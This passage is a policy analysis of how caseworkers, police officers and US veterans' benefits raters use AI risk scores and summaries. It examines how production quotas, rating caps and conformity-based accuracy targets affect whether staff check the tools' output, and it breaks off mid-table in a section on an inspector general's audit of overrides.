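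The researchers randomly selected families for whom the teams could consult a risk score. The teams handled the other families as usual. The trial had a sample of 4,681 and involved about 170 workers. The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the estimated chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. It was based on past child welfare records, which the workers could already look up. Workers did not have to open the tool or follow it, but teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

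Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm to children. The agency's own records would have been a poor guide, because an agency that investigates fewer families also discovers less abuse. Children whose families were in the group with the tool had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, which also covered signs of abuse and neglect, was 0.05 standard deviations lower. This average difference is small, but it came largely from fewer cases in the most severe 1 percent of the scale, which included more than half of the children with hospital-confirmed maltreatment.

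The teams achieved this without investigating more families. They investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those who stayed in better health, but they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. An auditor who measured only how closely decisions matched scores could have concluded that the tool made no difference.

According to Grimon and Mills, the tool helped because it changed what the teams paid attention to. In the notes from the discussions, they found more emphasis on matters the score did not cover, such as who lived in the household and what had changed since earlier reports. Because the score condensed the family's history into one number, workers may have spent less effort searching old files and more on the new allegation. The gains were greatest in complicated cases, including those where the team had written that it was unsure.

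The family at highest risk is also not always the one that an investigation would help most. Suppose one family has a score of 18 because of several old reports, and a social worker already visits it every week. Another has a score of 9, but the caller says that a violent former partner has just moved back in. An investigation may do more good in the second family. Grimon and Mills think that the workers took such differences into account, which a tool trained to predict removals from home could not do.

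The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop in injuries. Random selection gives good grounds for believing that the tool caused the drop, but the explanation rests on the teams' notes, and people do not write down everything they consider. The score alone did not decide any group of families' cases, since that would have been neither lawful nor practical, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how such a system would have performed. They estimated that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done by itself, and that requiring workers to investigate high-scoring families would not have helped.

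The trial also addresses the fear that risk scores will reinforce discrimination. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children, even after the researchers accounted for differences in risk. With it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the researchers detected no resulting increase in harm. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were about half as large in the group with the tool, but this result was not statistically significant. Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample, so the findings about them are particularly uncertain.

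The tool seems to have reduced a kind of variation that was hard to justify in decisions about low-scoring Black children, and it may have given more weight to workers' reading of complicated cases. A tool can both narrow workers' discretion and help them use it better within the same office.

The trial took place in one county, so it cannot show how other agencies would fare. The researchers did not deliberately give the teams any wrong scores, so it also cannot show how the teams would have reacted to a badly mistaken one. Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool, co-leads the research programme that includes the study, but the researchers registered the trial in advance and measured harm with hospital data that neither she nor the agency controlled.

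In an earlier study of the same question, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) examined child welfare screeners who saw erroneous scores. Grimon and Mills group that paper with several others which found that experts could partly make up for an algorithm's faults by using context and considering aims it ignored. Those studies relied on circumstances the researchers had not arranged, which makes it harder to rule out other causes. The newer trial adds random selection and a measure of what later happened to the children. Grimon and Mills also mention a trial of a similar tool in another agency, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), which found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted that trial, and it was too small to detect effects on children.

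### Selective adherence

Selective adherence, which is distinct from automation bias, is the tendency to follow advice that fits what one already believes and discount advice that does not. Suppose an official thinks claimants usually invent sick relatives, and a man gives that excuse for missing his interview. She agrees if the tool recommends closing his claim and overrides it if it recommends accepting his excuse. Because her record contains both agreements and overrides, she may appear to exercise independent judgment, but the tool has not changed her decisions.

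Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran an early experimental test of the two ideas in public decision-making. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen report in *‘Just like I thought’* that AI recommendations in that study did not override people's existing stereotypes, and that people were more likely to trust recommendations that fitted those stereotypes. The study did not find automation bias.

Selten and colleagues tested whether professional knowledge had a similar effect. They sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch police officers in 2021, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios: a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to choose which of two places to go to in order to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the places.

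Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed officers to learn which place most would choose by instinct. After a robbery at a cash machine, for example, officers expect the offenders to drive off on a motorway. The system recommended the expected place to some participants and the other place to the rest. It also gave some participants a short reason for the recommendation.

Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. When the system gave no reason, trust averaged 5.26 for recommendations that matched professional instinct and 4.73 for those that went against it. When the system gave a reason, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Matching professional instinct had a statistically significant effect on trust, but giving a reason did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

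In Selten and colleagues' study, officers trusted recommendations that went against their instinct somewhat less than those that matched it, but did not reject them. Even the conflicting recommendations scored above 4, the middle of the trust scale, so the paper's conclusion that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought is too strong. The link between trust and behaviour was modest. One extra point of trust went with about 28 percent higher odds of following the recommendation, and a match raised trust by only about 0.4 points. Through trust alone, a match would therefore raise the odds by roughly 10 percent, though it could also affect the choice in other ways.

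The analysis also cannot separate deference from agreement, because it does not show how many officers would have chosen each place without advice. The researchers dropped a group that had received no recommendation because it did not help to test their hypotheses. Neither place was objectively correct, so whether the officers' preference for familiar advice was a mistake or protected the public depends on whether the system had better or worse information than they did.

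Selective adherence limits what human review can achieve. Officials will not notice the effect of a prejudice they share with the tool, and they will override advice that might have corrected their own. Human review works best when officials and the tool tend to make different mistakes, but a tool trained on the agency's past decisions may well repeat its staff's mistakes.

The later experiment in Los Angeles shows that people do not always keep their own view. Many caseworkers who would have answered correctly adopted the chatbot's wrong answer, which selective adherence alone would not predict. On the 35 questions tested with both correct and incorrect suggestions, caseworkers gave a wrong answer 27 percent of the time after seeing a correct suggestion. Some may have been sticking to a mistaken belief. Unlike Portela and colleagues in their test of RisCanvi, the researchers did not ask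 for an answer before showing the suggestion, so they could not tell whether caseworkers held a mistaken belief, distrusted chatbots in general or clicked in a hurry.

### Why the results differ

The child protection teams had the caller's account of what had just happened, while the tool had only information about the family's past. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had no such advantage, because the question and the client card contained everything they needed except knowledge of the rules, and the better chatbots were more reliable on the rules than they were. People with separate information have a reason to depart from the advice and some means of judging it, unlike people who simply know less about the same subject.

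Confidence probably also plays a part. Dutch officers learn in training, and often from experience, how offenders flee, so they already had their own view when they took the survey. In Los Angeles, only seven of the 125 caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material in the test. The caseworkers may have given up correct answers because they were never sure of them. If so, those with more experience should have done better, but years of experience made little difference to the scores. Half of the participants had worked in the field for three years or less, however, so this is a weak test of whether long experience helps.

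The tools also gave different kinds of help. A team that sees a risk score of 14 still has to discuss the family and decide what to do. The chatbot gave an answer and a written argument for it, which people can adopt without reasoning for themselves. Discussion may also have helped, since Grimon and Mills found that the tool reduced disparities more in larger teams, although the agency did not assign workers to teams at random. The caseworkers in Los Angeles and the Dutch officers answered alone at a screen.

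Real consequences may explain some of the remaining difference. A social worker who misjudges a report can leave a child with an abuser, while nobody went hungry because of a wrong answer in the Los Angeles test. High stakes may make people take more care, but they may also make people follow the tool to protect themselves from blame. The existing experiments differ in too many ways to show which effect is stronger.

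Some of the apparent disagreement arises because some studies measure officials' attitudes and others measure their behaviour. The Dutch study's main finding is about how much officers said they trusted a recommendation. In Los Angeles, three quarters of the caseworkers who saw suggestions called them very or extremely helpful, but the caseworkers could not tell how accurate the suggestions were. Satisfaction with a tool is therefore poor evidence of its quality.

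The same caution applies to surveys of how much discretion officials feel they have, or how accountable they feel for a decision made with AI. Officials may override the tool as often as before even if they feel that it now makes the decision, or may always follow it while feeling fully in charge. These feelings still matter to an agency because someone who no longer feels accountable for a result may put less effort into the next case, but researchers would have to observe later cases to know.

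None of these three experiments varied workload or the way managers appraised staff. The nearest thing to evidence is how accuracy changed over the 45 questions of the Los Angeles test. Among caseworkers without a chatbot, accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points with each question, or roughly 13 points from the first to the last. It rose slightly among those who saw suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues think survey fatigue may have set in, and the suggestions may have helped people who were getting tired. But everyone answered the same number of questions, and nobody's job depended on the score.

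The child protection teams worked under time pressure with or without the tool, so the trial shows what the tool added in a busy office but not whether it would have done more or less good in a quieter one. Researchers would have to vary both the tool and the target to separate their effects. They could give a daily quota to half of a group of officials, then give the tool to half of those with a quota and half of those without. If wrong advice reduced accuracy by 10 points among officials without a quota and by 25 among those with one, the extra 15 points would come from the combination of wrong advice and the quota. An agency could remove that extra loss by changing the quota rather than the software.

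## Throughput targets and the time left for checking

A quota can make an AI tool's mistakes more damaging, because an official who stops to check the tool's output loses time she needs for the next case. Whether she checks depends on how long it takes, how useful she expects it to be and what happens to her if she misses the target. Both changes can be seen at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which introduced an AI tool and raised its demands on staff within a few years of each other, but their effects are hard to tell apart.

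### When a check is worth the time

An official who receives a summary or a recommendation can accept it, or she can open the file and check. From her point of view, a check makes sense if the harm she expects it to prevent is worth more than the minutes it takes:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *λ* × *v*

Here *p* is the chance that the tool's output is wrong, *d* is the chance that her check would catch the mistake, and *L* is the loss if the mistake goes through. The check takes *v* minutes, and *λ* is what she could gain by spending one minute on something else.

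Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases, a check catches 60 percent of its errors, and each error that gets through does 200 points of harm. A check then prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 200 = 12 points of harm. If it takes 15 minutes, it is worth doing when a minute is worth half a point (7.5 points in total), but not when a minute is worth a whole point (15 points in total).

A quota raises *λ*. On a day with no target, the minutes she saves by not checking may be worth little to her. When she is one case short of her quota and could lose her job over it, those minutes are worth a great deal, even though the tool and the file are the same.

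The other terms can change too. She acts on her own estimate of *p*, and the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment could not tell how accurate their chatbots were. Her *L* may be smaller than the claimant's, because the claimant bears the loss and she feels it only if her conscience troubles her or someone holds her responsible. A summary that links each statement to a page in the file reduces *v*. Tiredness probably reduces *d*.

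A more accurate tool can lead to more errors reaching claimants. When a minute is worth half a point, the official in the example checks every case. In 100 cases the tool makes ten errors, she catches six, and four reach claimants. If an upgrade halves the tool's error rate, a check prevents only six points of harm on average but still takes time worth 7.5. She therefore stops checking, and all five remaining errors reach claimants. By her own reckoning, the 25 hours she saves justify this. Whether claimants benefit from those hours depends on what the agency does with them.

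### Six, seven or eight cases a day

Suppose an official works a 480-minute day and takes 80 minutes to read a file and decide the case, so she finishes six cases. Her agency then gives her a tool that summarises the file, which cuts the time per case to 60 minutes, not counting any checking.

| Daily target | Minutes needed with the tool | Minutes left for checking | Minutes left per case |
|---|---|---|---|
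| 6 cases | 360 | 120 | 20 |
| 7 cases | 420 | 60 | about 9 |
| 8 cases | 480 | 0 | 0 |

If a proper check takes 15 minutes, a target of six cases lets her check every one with half an hour to spare. With a target of seven, she can check four and has to pick which. With a target of eight, she cannot check any.

An agency that chose eight cases a day could truthfully report that the tool had raised output by a third. But the original 80 minutes included time for her to read the file herself, which is how she would have noticed a fact that the summary left out. At eight cases a day, she no longer has that time. She still has the same legal discretion, but she can base her decisions only on what the tool shows her.

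The tool is the same in each row, so the target alone explains the difference between them. But the tool made the higher target possible, because nobody could have finished eight cases at 80 minutes each without it. The agency may also overestimate how much time the tool saves. If each case takes 65 minutes, eight cases take 520 minutes, and she has to work late or read less of the summary as well.

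### Measured and unmeasured work

As Lipsky noted, managers count closed cases because they cannot easily observe care. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines this problem using a worker whose tasks compete for her time and attention, and whose employer can measure only some of them well. It finds that a stronger reward for the measured work draws effort away from the rest. In one of its examples, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. An employer who cares enough about the unmeasured work may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the measured work.

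The result depends on the tasks competing with each other. If a badly decided case came back to the same official and she had to correct it without credit, careful checking would help her meet her target. But in many agencies a different person handles the appeal, often months later, and may get credit for closing the case again.

Laboratory experiments support parts of this account. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. In the formula, accountability for accuracy increases the *L* that the person feels.

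Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) studied time pressure more directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants solved logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed how they used the help and which kinds benefited them most, and people who tended to over-rely on AI behaved differently from others. Neither experiment involved officials who could lose their jobs over a quota, so a benefits agency cannot use either one to estimate how many more errors a higher target would let through.

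### Automated Decision Support at the veterans' agency

VA pays disability benefits to former members of the armed forces. A claims rater decides how disabled a veteran is as a result of military service and assigns a percentage rating, which determines the monthly payment. The evidence can run to thousands of pages.

The department's main AI tool for this work is Automated Decision Support. The War Horse, a news outlet that covers military affairs, reports that the tool is part of a $485 million contract with IBM. It searches the veteran's file and other federal records for key evidence and compiles a summary sheet for the rater. VA first used it for conditions that the law presumes to result from military service, and has since extended it to more than 170 diagnostic codes.

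Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* covers a congressional hearing in April 2026 at which Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, described what raters see. The tool might check whether a sailor served within 12 nautical miles of a certain area on the relevant dates, and the rater then sees on screen that this requirement "has been satisfied". Devlin said the tool makes no decisions and will not deny a claim. Her colleague Sandra Flint added that a rater who finds something missing can look for it.

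Flint's answer shows that raters are allowed to check the summary, but not that they have time to. They also have to suspect that something is missing before they will look for it. VA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported in 2023 that the tool had missed relevant information and identified false evidence. Fox News reported that the inspector general's review of automated claims for high blood pressure found several incorrect decisions caused by the system's incomplete data, even though staff made the final decision on each claim. VA has since improved the tool, and The War Horse reports that the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025.

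Jason Anderson, a rater who left VA in May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed or correct an error. This is one rater's experience with a version that VA has since updated many times, but it illustrates a risk in setting targets by the time a tool is expected to save. If a target is based on complete summaries, a rater who stops to fix incomplete ones falls behind a colleague who doesn't.

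FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, made a similar complaint at a later hearing. She said that VA punishes staff for missing production standards without giving them reliable tools, and that claims examiners feel like unpaid software testers. At the same hearing, the department's acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That assurance does not cover all VA benefits. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes a separate system that creates decisions, awards and letters for some survivors of veterans who died from service-connected causes.

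### Quotas, availability and overtime

The most detailed account of the targets is NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, a news investigation based on interviews and internal data. Claims staff must meet production targets and spend 80 percent of their working hours over the year actively working on cases. Anyone who misses either target faces a performance improvement plan, which can lead to dismissal. Employees said that managers no longer make allowances for training, meetings with supervisors or computer failures. Someone who took the government's full 12 weeks of paid parental leave would automatically miss the 80 percent target, because 12 weeks is 23 percent of the year.

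Checking a file presumably counts as work on a case, so the 80 percent rule does not directly discourage it. But the rule penalises time spent on training, which could help staff learn to recognise a faulty summary. The production target, rather than this rule, limits the minutes for each claim.

VA also offered staff a collective reward of an extra day off and ten days of working from home if the agency cut its backlog of claims pending for at least 125 days to 64,000. The backlog fell below 70,000 but missed the goal, so staff got nothing. According to several employees, an appeal against a denial resets the claim's clock to zero. A hasty denial can therefore improve the backlog figure even if the veteran is entitled to the benefit and later wins it.

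Mandatory overtime rose from 20 to 25 hours a month in 2025. The War Horse reports that it began in May, stopped during the government shutdown in October and resumed in December. Extra hours can give raters more time to check if the required output does not rise in proportion, but they can also leave raters too tired to check well. Anderson often worked from early morning on weekends to avoid missing more time with his children.

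Attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals draft decisions for veterans who contest a denial. A VA spokesman confirmed to The War Horse that the board's top attorneys must now draft an average of four decisions a week, up from three, and said the change reflected the abilities of the most experienced attorneys. In a 40-hour week, this reduces the time for each decision, including reading, from 13 hours and 20 minutes to ten hours.

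Many of the attorneys disagree. In a survey their union commissioned, about 97 percent of respondents said the new quotas had made factual or legal errors more likely, and 93 percent said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review of an appeal. NOTUS does not report how many attorneys answered. The union opposes the quotas, and attorneys who feel strongly about them may have been the most likely to respond, so the percentages could overstate the problem.

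One attorney told NOTUS about a more specific change. Colleagues who find a mistake in a case send it back to the regional office without looking for others, the attorney said, because they have a production goal to meet. Holmström and Milgrom's result predicts this behavior if a case sent back after one mistake counts as much as a complete review. The veteran may then wait months for a correction and have to appeal again over another mistake that was already in the file.

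These accounts attribute the attorneys' loss of reading time to the quotas, not to an AI tool. Pressure on the board also predates the current administration and the recent growth in AI. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by SIEPR, a research institute at Stanford University, reports that the board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62 percent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still describing large workloads and time pressure at the board in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). The union, AFGE Local 17, says in *Performance Standards Changes* that in May 2024 managers proposed strict enforcement of the quota every four months. By January 2025 the union was contesting a change to the productivity standard for more than 1,000 attorneys, according to Massey's *Step 3 Grievance for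 unilaterally changing a critical element* (2025).

It has since become easier for managers to impose such standards. VA Secretary Doug Collins terminated the department's union agreements in 2025, which allowed him to set new conditions without negotiation while the courts considered the matter. In March 2026 a judge ordered VA to reinstate its main union agreement, but AFGE Local 17 says in its *Links and Documents for Board Attorneys* that the board has refused to restore the separate agreement on attorneys' standards.

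### Faster decisions, more denials

Devlin told Congress that VA's average time to process a claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 days in the spring of 2026. For a veteran who cannot work, two fewer months without income is a large benefit, and any judgment of the quotas has to take it into account.

Denials have also become more common. VA denied 35 percent of claims in fiscal year 2024, 38 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025), according to internal data obtained by NOTUS. In that quarter, it completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same months two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer, so about 39,000 more claims ended without a grant.

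A hurried rater who relies on an incomplete summary could well deny a valid claim, since the evidence the tool misses will usually favour the veteran. But a higher denial rate does not establish that this happened, because many denials are correct and the mix of claims may have changed. For example, veterans with the strongest cases under the PACT Act, a 2022 law on toxic exposure, may have applied first. Having the same people review a sample of denied files from each year under the same standard would provide better evidence.

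Appeals are also ambiguous evidence. NOTUS reports that pending higher-level reviews, in which a senior reviewer looks at a claim again, have doubled since January 2025. Devlin told Congress that the total number of appeals had risen but the rate had stayed at about 11 percent. Both can be true, because more decisions produce more appeals at the same rate, and pending reviews also accumulate when reviewers cannot keep pace.

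Lisa Van Haeren, who directs evaluations and audits at the inspector general's office, told NOTUS that the benefits agency is so focused on production that "it's at the expense of quality". VA replies that it has cut the backlog dramatically while its internal measure of accuracy has improved. Van Haeren says her auditors find more errors than the department does, so the dispute over speed is partly about how to count errors.

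### What the tool contributed

VA officials give technology much of the credit for faster decisions. In GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Modernization Effort Dramatically Cuts Benefits Claims Backlog*, Orifici attributes the smaller backlog directly to better systems and workflows. Gallucci (2026), representing the Veterans of Foreign Wars, an organisation that helps veterans file claims, credits hiring, mandatory overtime and the staff's own effort as well as technology in *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, a statement to Congress.

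Hiring is a strong rival explanation. The War Horse reports that VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, while NOTUS reports an increase of 7,300 before the expected surge in claims. New raters are slow at first and speed up with experience. Pending claims had already fallen by nearly half between early 2024 and January 2025, before the new administration increased overtime and tightened the targets. The workforce has since shrunk, by 2,400 claims processors according to NOTUS and 2,700 according to Budzinski, so hiring cannot explain why the improvement continued, though the remaining staff's experience might.

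The PACT Act complicates matters further because it affected the number of claims, their difficulty and the technology at once. It brought in more than 3.5 million claims, which helped to create the backlog. It also presumed a link to military service for more conditions, which spares veterans from proving the cause, and required VA to modernise its claims systems.

Average waiting times are a poor guide to how long raters spend on a claim. Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse that gathering and interpreting the evidence and informing the veteran took up about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending. Making the decision was one of the quickest parts. According to Gallucci, the delays now come almost entirely from obtaining records and medical examinations, while the stages that VA controls directly take days. If a hospital sends its records faster,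 a claim can therefore be decided two months sooner without the rater having any more time to read them.

Gallucci also reports that the average claim took 378 days at the end of fiscal year 2013, 152 days in 2024 and 121 days in 2025. Most of the improvement therefore came before the latest push for speed. He credits VA's success in overcoming the 2013 backlog mainly to the switch from paper to electronic files.

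Because VA introduced Automated Decision Support for some conditions before others, it could estimate the tool's effect more reliably. A researcher could compare the time raters spent and the errors they made on a condition before and after the tool covered it. Conditions not yet covered would show what was changing for other reasons, such as overtime and new staff. If the tool did more harm in offices or periods with higher quotas, that would be evidence of the combined effect in the eight-case day example. The comparison could still be biased, since VA may have started with the conditions that were easiest to automate.

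NOTUS quotes Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, as saying that overburdened staff have an incentive to think "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Debus sees the department's decisions from outside and was describing an incentive, not what he had observed raters do. Automated Decision Support also gives raters a summary of the evidence, not a rating to approve, so they still have to decide the percentage themselves.

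VA did plan a tool that would have fitted his description better. Its inventory of AI systems, published in December 2025, included Smart Ratings Recommendation, which would propose a rating for staff to review and approve. A spokesman told The War Horse that the department has paused the project indefinitely. Under the present system, even a hurried rater has to do some reasoning to get from the evidence to a rating. If the software also proposed the rating, she could finish the case without that reasoning, and skipping it would help her meet a production target.

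### The federal cap on high ratings

Another change may increase the pressure on staff time in many American agencies. In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets employment rules for the federal civil service, announced new regulations on performance ratings. Kupor (2026) explains in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* that the regulations removed a ban on requiring managers to give each rating to a set proportion of staff, and stopped employees from challenging their ratings through grievance procedures.

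OPM then limited the top two of the five rating levels to 40 percent of employees for fiscal year 2026. A message to NASA staff, published by Cowing (2026) in *NASA FY26 Performance Expectations and Standards*, describes this as a maximum, not a goal. FEDmanager's *OPM Says New Performance Rating Rules Apply to Current Evaluation Cycle* reports that 43 percent of employees below the senior level received the top rating, Level 5, in 2024, which is more than the new limit allows for Levels 4 and 5 combined.

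A high rating may also become more valuable. OPM said that having fewer high performers should mean bigger bonuses for them, according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). OPM has made $25,000 bonuses easier to award (Newhouse, 2026, *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?*). It has also proposed giving ratings more weight in layoffs. Each Level 4 rating would count as 16 extra years of service and each Level 3 rating as 12, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Proposal Would Tie Federal Layoffs to Performance Ratings*.

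The first ratings under the cap are only now being decided, so the likely effect on casework can only be inferred. Under the procedure in OPM's employee briefing, *Changes to Performance Management*, a supervisor gives each person a preliminary rating and ranks the group from highest to lowest. A panel of senior staff then compares people across work units and assigns the final ratings. Panel members may never have seen an individual claims rater's work, and the number of claims she closed is among the easiest things to compare. If they rely on that number, a rater near the cut-off has a strong reason to close one more claim instead of checking the last one. Accepting an AI summary without checking it would be the quickest way to close another.

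OPM's briefing states that the cap will not make employees compete within their teams, because agencies will apply it to larger groups, and that ratings will rest on documented accomplishments. A larger group reduces direct rivalry between close colleagues, but employees still compete for a limited number of places, and the panel relies more on evidence it can compare across offices. That evidence could include quality as well as volume, which would weaken the pressure to rush.

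The cap could also have the opposite effect on some people. A rater who expects to get Level 3 whatever she does gains nothing by rushing to exceed her required output, and might use the time to read more carefully or simply do less. Managers seem to worry that staff will do less. *IRS says it needs top performers* (Heckman, 2026) reports that a division of the US tax agency has warned staff who get lower ratings against "deliberately choosing mediocrity". The pressure to rush is thus likely to be strongest among people close to the cut-off and weakest among those with no prospect of reaching it.

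Researchers may be able to run an early test at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for asylum and other immigration benefits. *'It's The Price is Right'* (Wagner, 2026) reports a whistleblower's claim that the agency imposed a fixed distribution of ratings in 2025, months before the government lifted the ban. If the claim is true, researchers could compare how long officers spent on similar cases, and how often reviewers found errors, before and after the agency's change.

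### Counting the use of AI

An agency could also set targets for the use of AI itself. Federal agencies publish counts of their AI systems, and some managers may track licences or logins, but neither practice requires an official to use a tool a certain number of times. The consultant Gleb Tsipursky, writing in FedScoop (*Federal AI adoption metrics miss the human factor*), warns against reading too much into such figures. A count of logins does not show whether an employee avoids a tool because she fears for her job, does not know whether she is allowed to use it, or has caught it making a mistake about someone's eligibility.

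A usage target would add to the pressure of a production target. If an official found a tool unreliable for complicated claims and read those files herself, she would lose time toward the production target and credit toward the usage target. Her agency would also miss a warning about the tool, because she would keep opening it to meet the usage target and the usage figures would stay high.

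## Accuracy targets and the rules for overriding a tool

An agency that worries about rushed decisions can add an accuracy target to its production target, so that an official who skips a check risks failing a quality review. Whether this helps claimants depends on what the reviewers compare her decisions with, and on whether overriding the tool is harder for her than following it.

### What reviewers compare a decision with

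Suppose the official closed the claim of the man who missed his interview because his mother was ill. The most important question for him is whether he had good cause, given all the facts and a proper reading of the law. A reviewer can establish this only by deciding the case again from the start, which takes a lot of work. Where the law leaves discretion, two careful reviewers may reach different answers without either being wrong.

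Reviewing a file against a checklist is cheaper than reassessing the decision. The reviewer confirms that the official recorded the interview date, cited the right regulation and sent the right letter. The file can pass every check even if nobody considered whether, for example, looking after a sick parent is a good excuse.

An agency could instead count the decisions overturned on appeal. Someone outside the office would then review the decisions, but only those that people appeal. A claimant may not know that he can appeal, and one who is paid too much has no reason to. A tribunal may also overturn a decision because the claimant has produced new evidence, even though the first official may have made no mistake.

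The easiest way to measure accuracy is to compare staff decisions with the tool's own output, since software can do the counting. The target then measures how often staff agree with the tool.

Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the agency requires 98 percent "accuracy", measured as agreement with the tool. An official can then depart from the tool in at most 20 cases. Even if she chooses those 20 perfectly, 80 of the tool's errors remain and only 92 percent of her decisions are correct. If she corrected all 100 errors, every decision would be correct, but she would score 90 percent and miss the target. In general, if the tool is right in a share *q* of cases and the target *T* is higher than *q*, the largest share of correct decisions she can reach while meeting the target is *q* + (1 − *T*).

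Managers can create a conformity target without meaning to. If reviewers take the facts from the tool's summary instead of the file, they will miss whatever the summary left out, and so will an official who relied on it. An official who did find the missing fact may even look wrong to them.

NaviHealth, a private contractor in a public programme, reportedly set such a target openly. Its software predicted how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Many of them had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that the company, which belonged to the insurer UnitedHealth, wanted staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, or about five hours for a 20-day stay. If the target applied to an employee's average, staff could offset a longer stay for one patient with a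 shorter one for another, but they would still have a reason to resist any extension. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not decide coverage.

Chinese courts have reportedly used software that compares a judge's draft sentence with sentences in similar cases and issues an alert if the gap is large. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that judges who rejected the system's advice had to explain themselves in writing. China's Supreme People's Court said later that year that AI should only assist judges. Using other judges' sentences as the standard is easier to justify than using a company's prediction, because people who commit similar crimes should receive similar sentences. But if past sentences were too harsh, a judge who corrects this will set off the alert. The fact that the system issues alerts does not show how many judges change a sentence because of them.

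### Two accuracy figures at the veterans' agency

VA measures its accuracy on disability claims both by individual medical issue and by whole claim. The War Horse reports that in the spring of 2026 raters had decided about 94 percent of individual issues correctly over three months, against a target of 98 percent. They had processed only about 84 percent of whole claims correctly.

A claim often covers several conditions, and one mistake makes the whole claim wrong. If mistakes were independent, a claim with three conditions would have no mistakes 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 83 percent of the time, which is close to VA's figure for whole claims. A claim with ten conditions would have no mistakes only 54 percent of the time. Even if VA met its target of 98 percent, nearly one in five claims with ten conditions would contain a mistake.

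VA has missed the target for more than a decade. The accuracy rate for individual issues was close to 97 percent in the spring of 2022, and a spokesman said it had fallen to 90 percent by the end of the Biden administration. It has since recovered, and NOTUS reports a similar rise in the share of whole claims without errors, from about 79 percent in 2024 to about 83 percent. By VA's own measure, accuracy rose while managers were tightening the quotas. This counts against the view that the quotas made decisions worse, although accuracy might have risen further without them. Some people blame the earlier fall on the thousands of new staff VA hired, and those staff would have gained experience since then.

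The dispute is over how to measure accuracy. Lisa Van Haeren, whose auditors at the inspector general's office find more errors than VA does, told NOTUS that the benefits agency uses a limited checklist. Her team looks for any decision that conflicts with department policy or federal law. VA replies that its figures come from a statistically significant random sample. That doesn't address her objection, because a larger sample reduces the effect of chance but cannot reveal errors that the checklist does not cover. For example, if reviewers missed a third of the claims with errors, the true figure for whole claims would be 76 percent rather than 84, however many files they reviewed.

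Chance affects individual raters' scores. According to The War Horse, a specialist reviews three to five randomly selected claims from each rater every month, and colleagues audit some of those reviews. If a rater's sample has four claims with three issues each, one mistake among the 12 issues lowers the score to 92 percent, so the rater can reach 98 percent only with a perfect record. A rater whose true accuracy is 98 percent would fall short in about one month in five. One whose true accuracy is 94 percent would still get a perfect score in nearly half of all months.

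A small sample also weakens a rater's incentive to check. Suppose she decides 60 claims a month and a specialist reviews four. Every claim counts towards her production, but the specialist has only a one in 15 chance of reviewing a claim she got wrong. The rater's expected loss from a mistake is therefore a fifteenth of what it would be if someone reviewed every file.

Derek Debus, the veterans' lawyer, compared the reviews to police officers investigating themselves. He would rather count the appeals that succeed or go back for another decision. That would make errors look very common, since NOTUS reports that 9,600 of the more than 10,000 appeals that reached the federal veterans' court in fiscal year 2025 contained errors. But veterans and their lawyers thought these cases were worth taking to court after losing at the appeals board. The figure shows that serious errors get through the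 department's internal appeals, but it doesn't measure how common such errors are among ordinary claims.

### The inspector general's audit of overrides

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (May 2026) examined what happens when claims staff override their software. VBA is the part of VA that decides benefit claims. The software here is the rules-based warnings and calculators in the system raters use to record decisions, not the AI tool that summarises evidence.

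Staff made about 50,800 overrides from April to September 2024. The auditors drew a random sample of 298, sampling some rare types of override more heavily. They set aside 54 that did not match a final decision and checked the remaining 244 against law and policy. They then weighted the results to estimate the total for all overrides.

| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Files checked | Estimated unwarranted | Warranted but badly justified |
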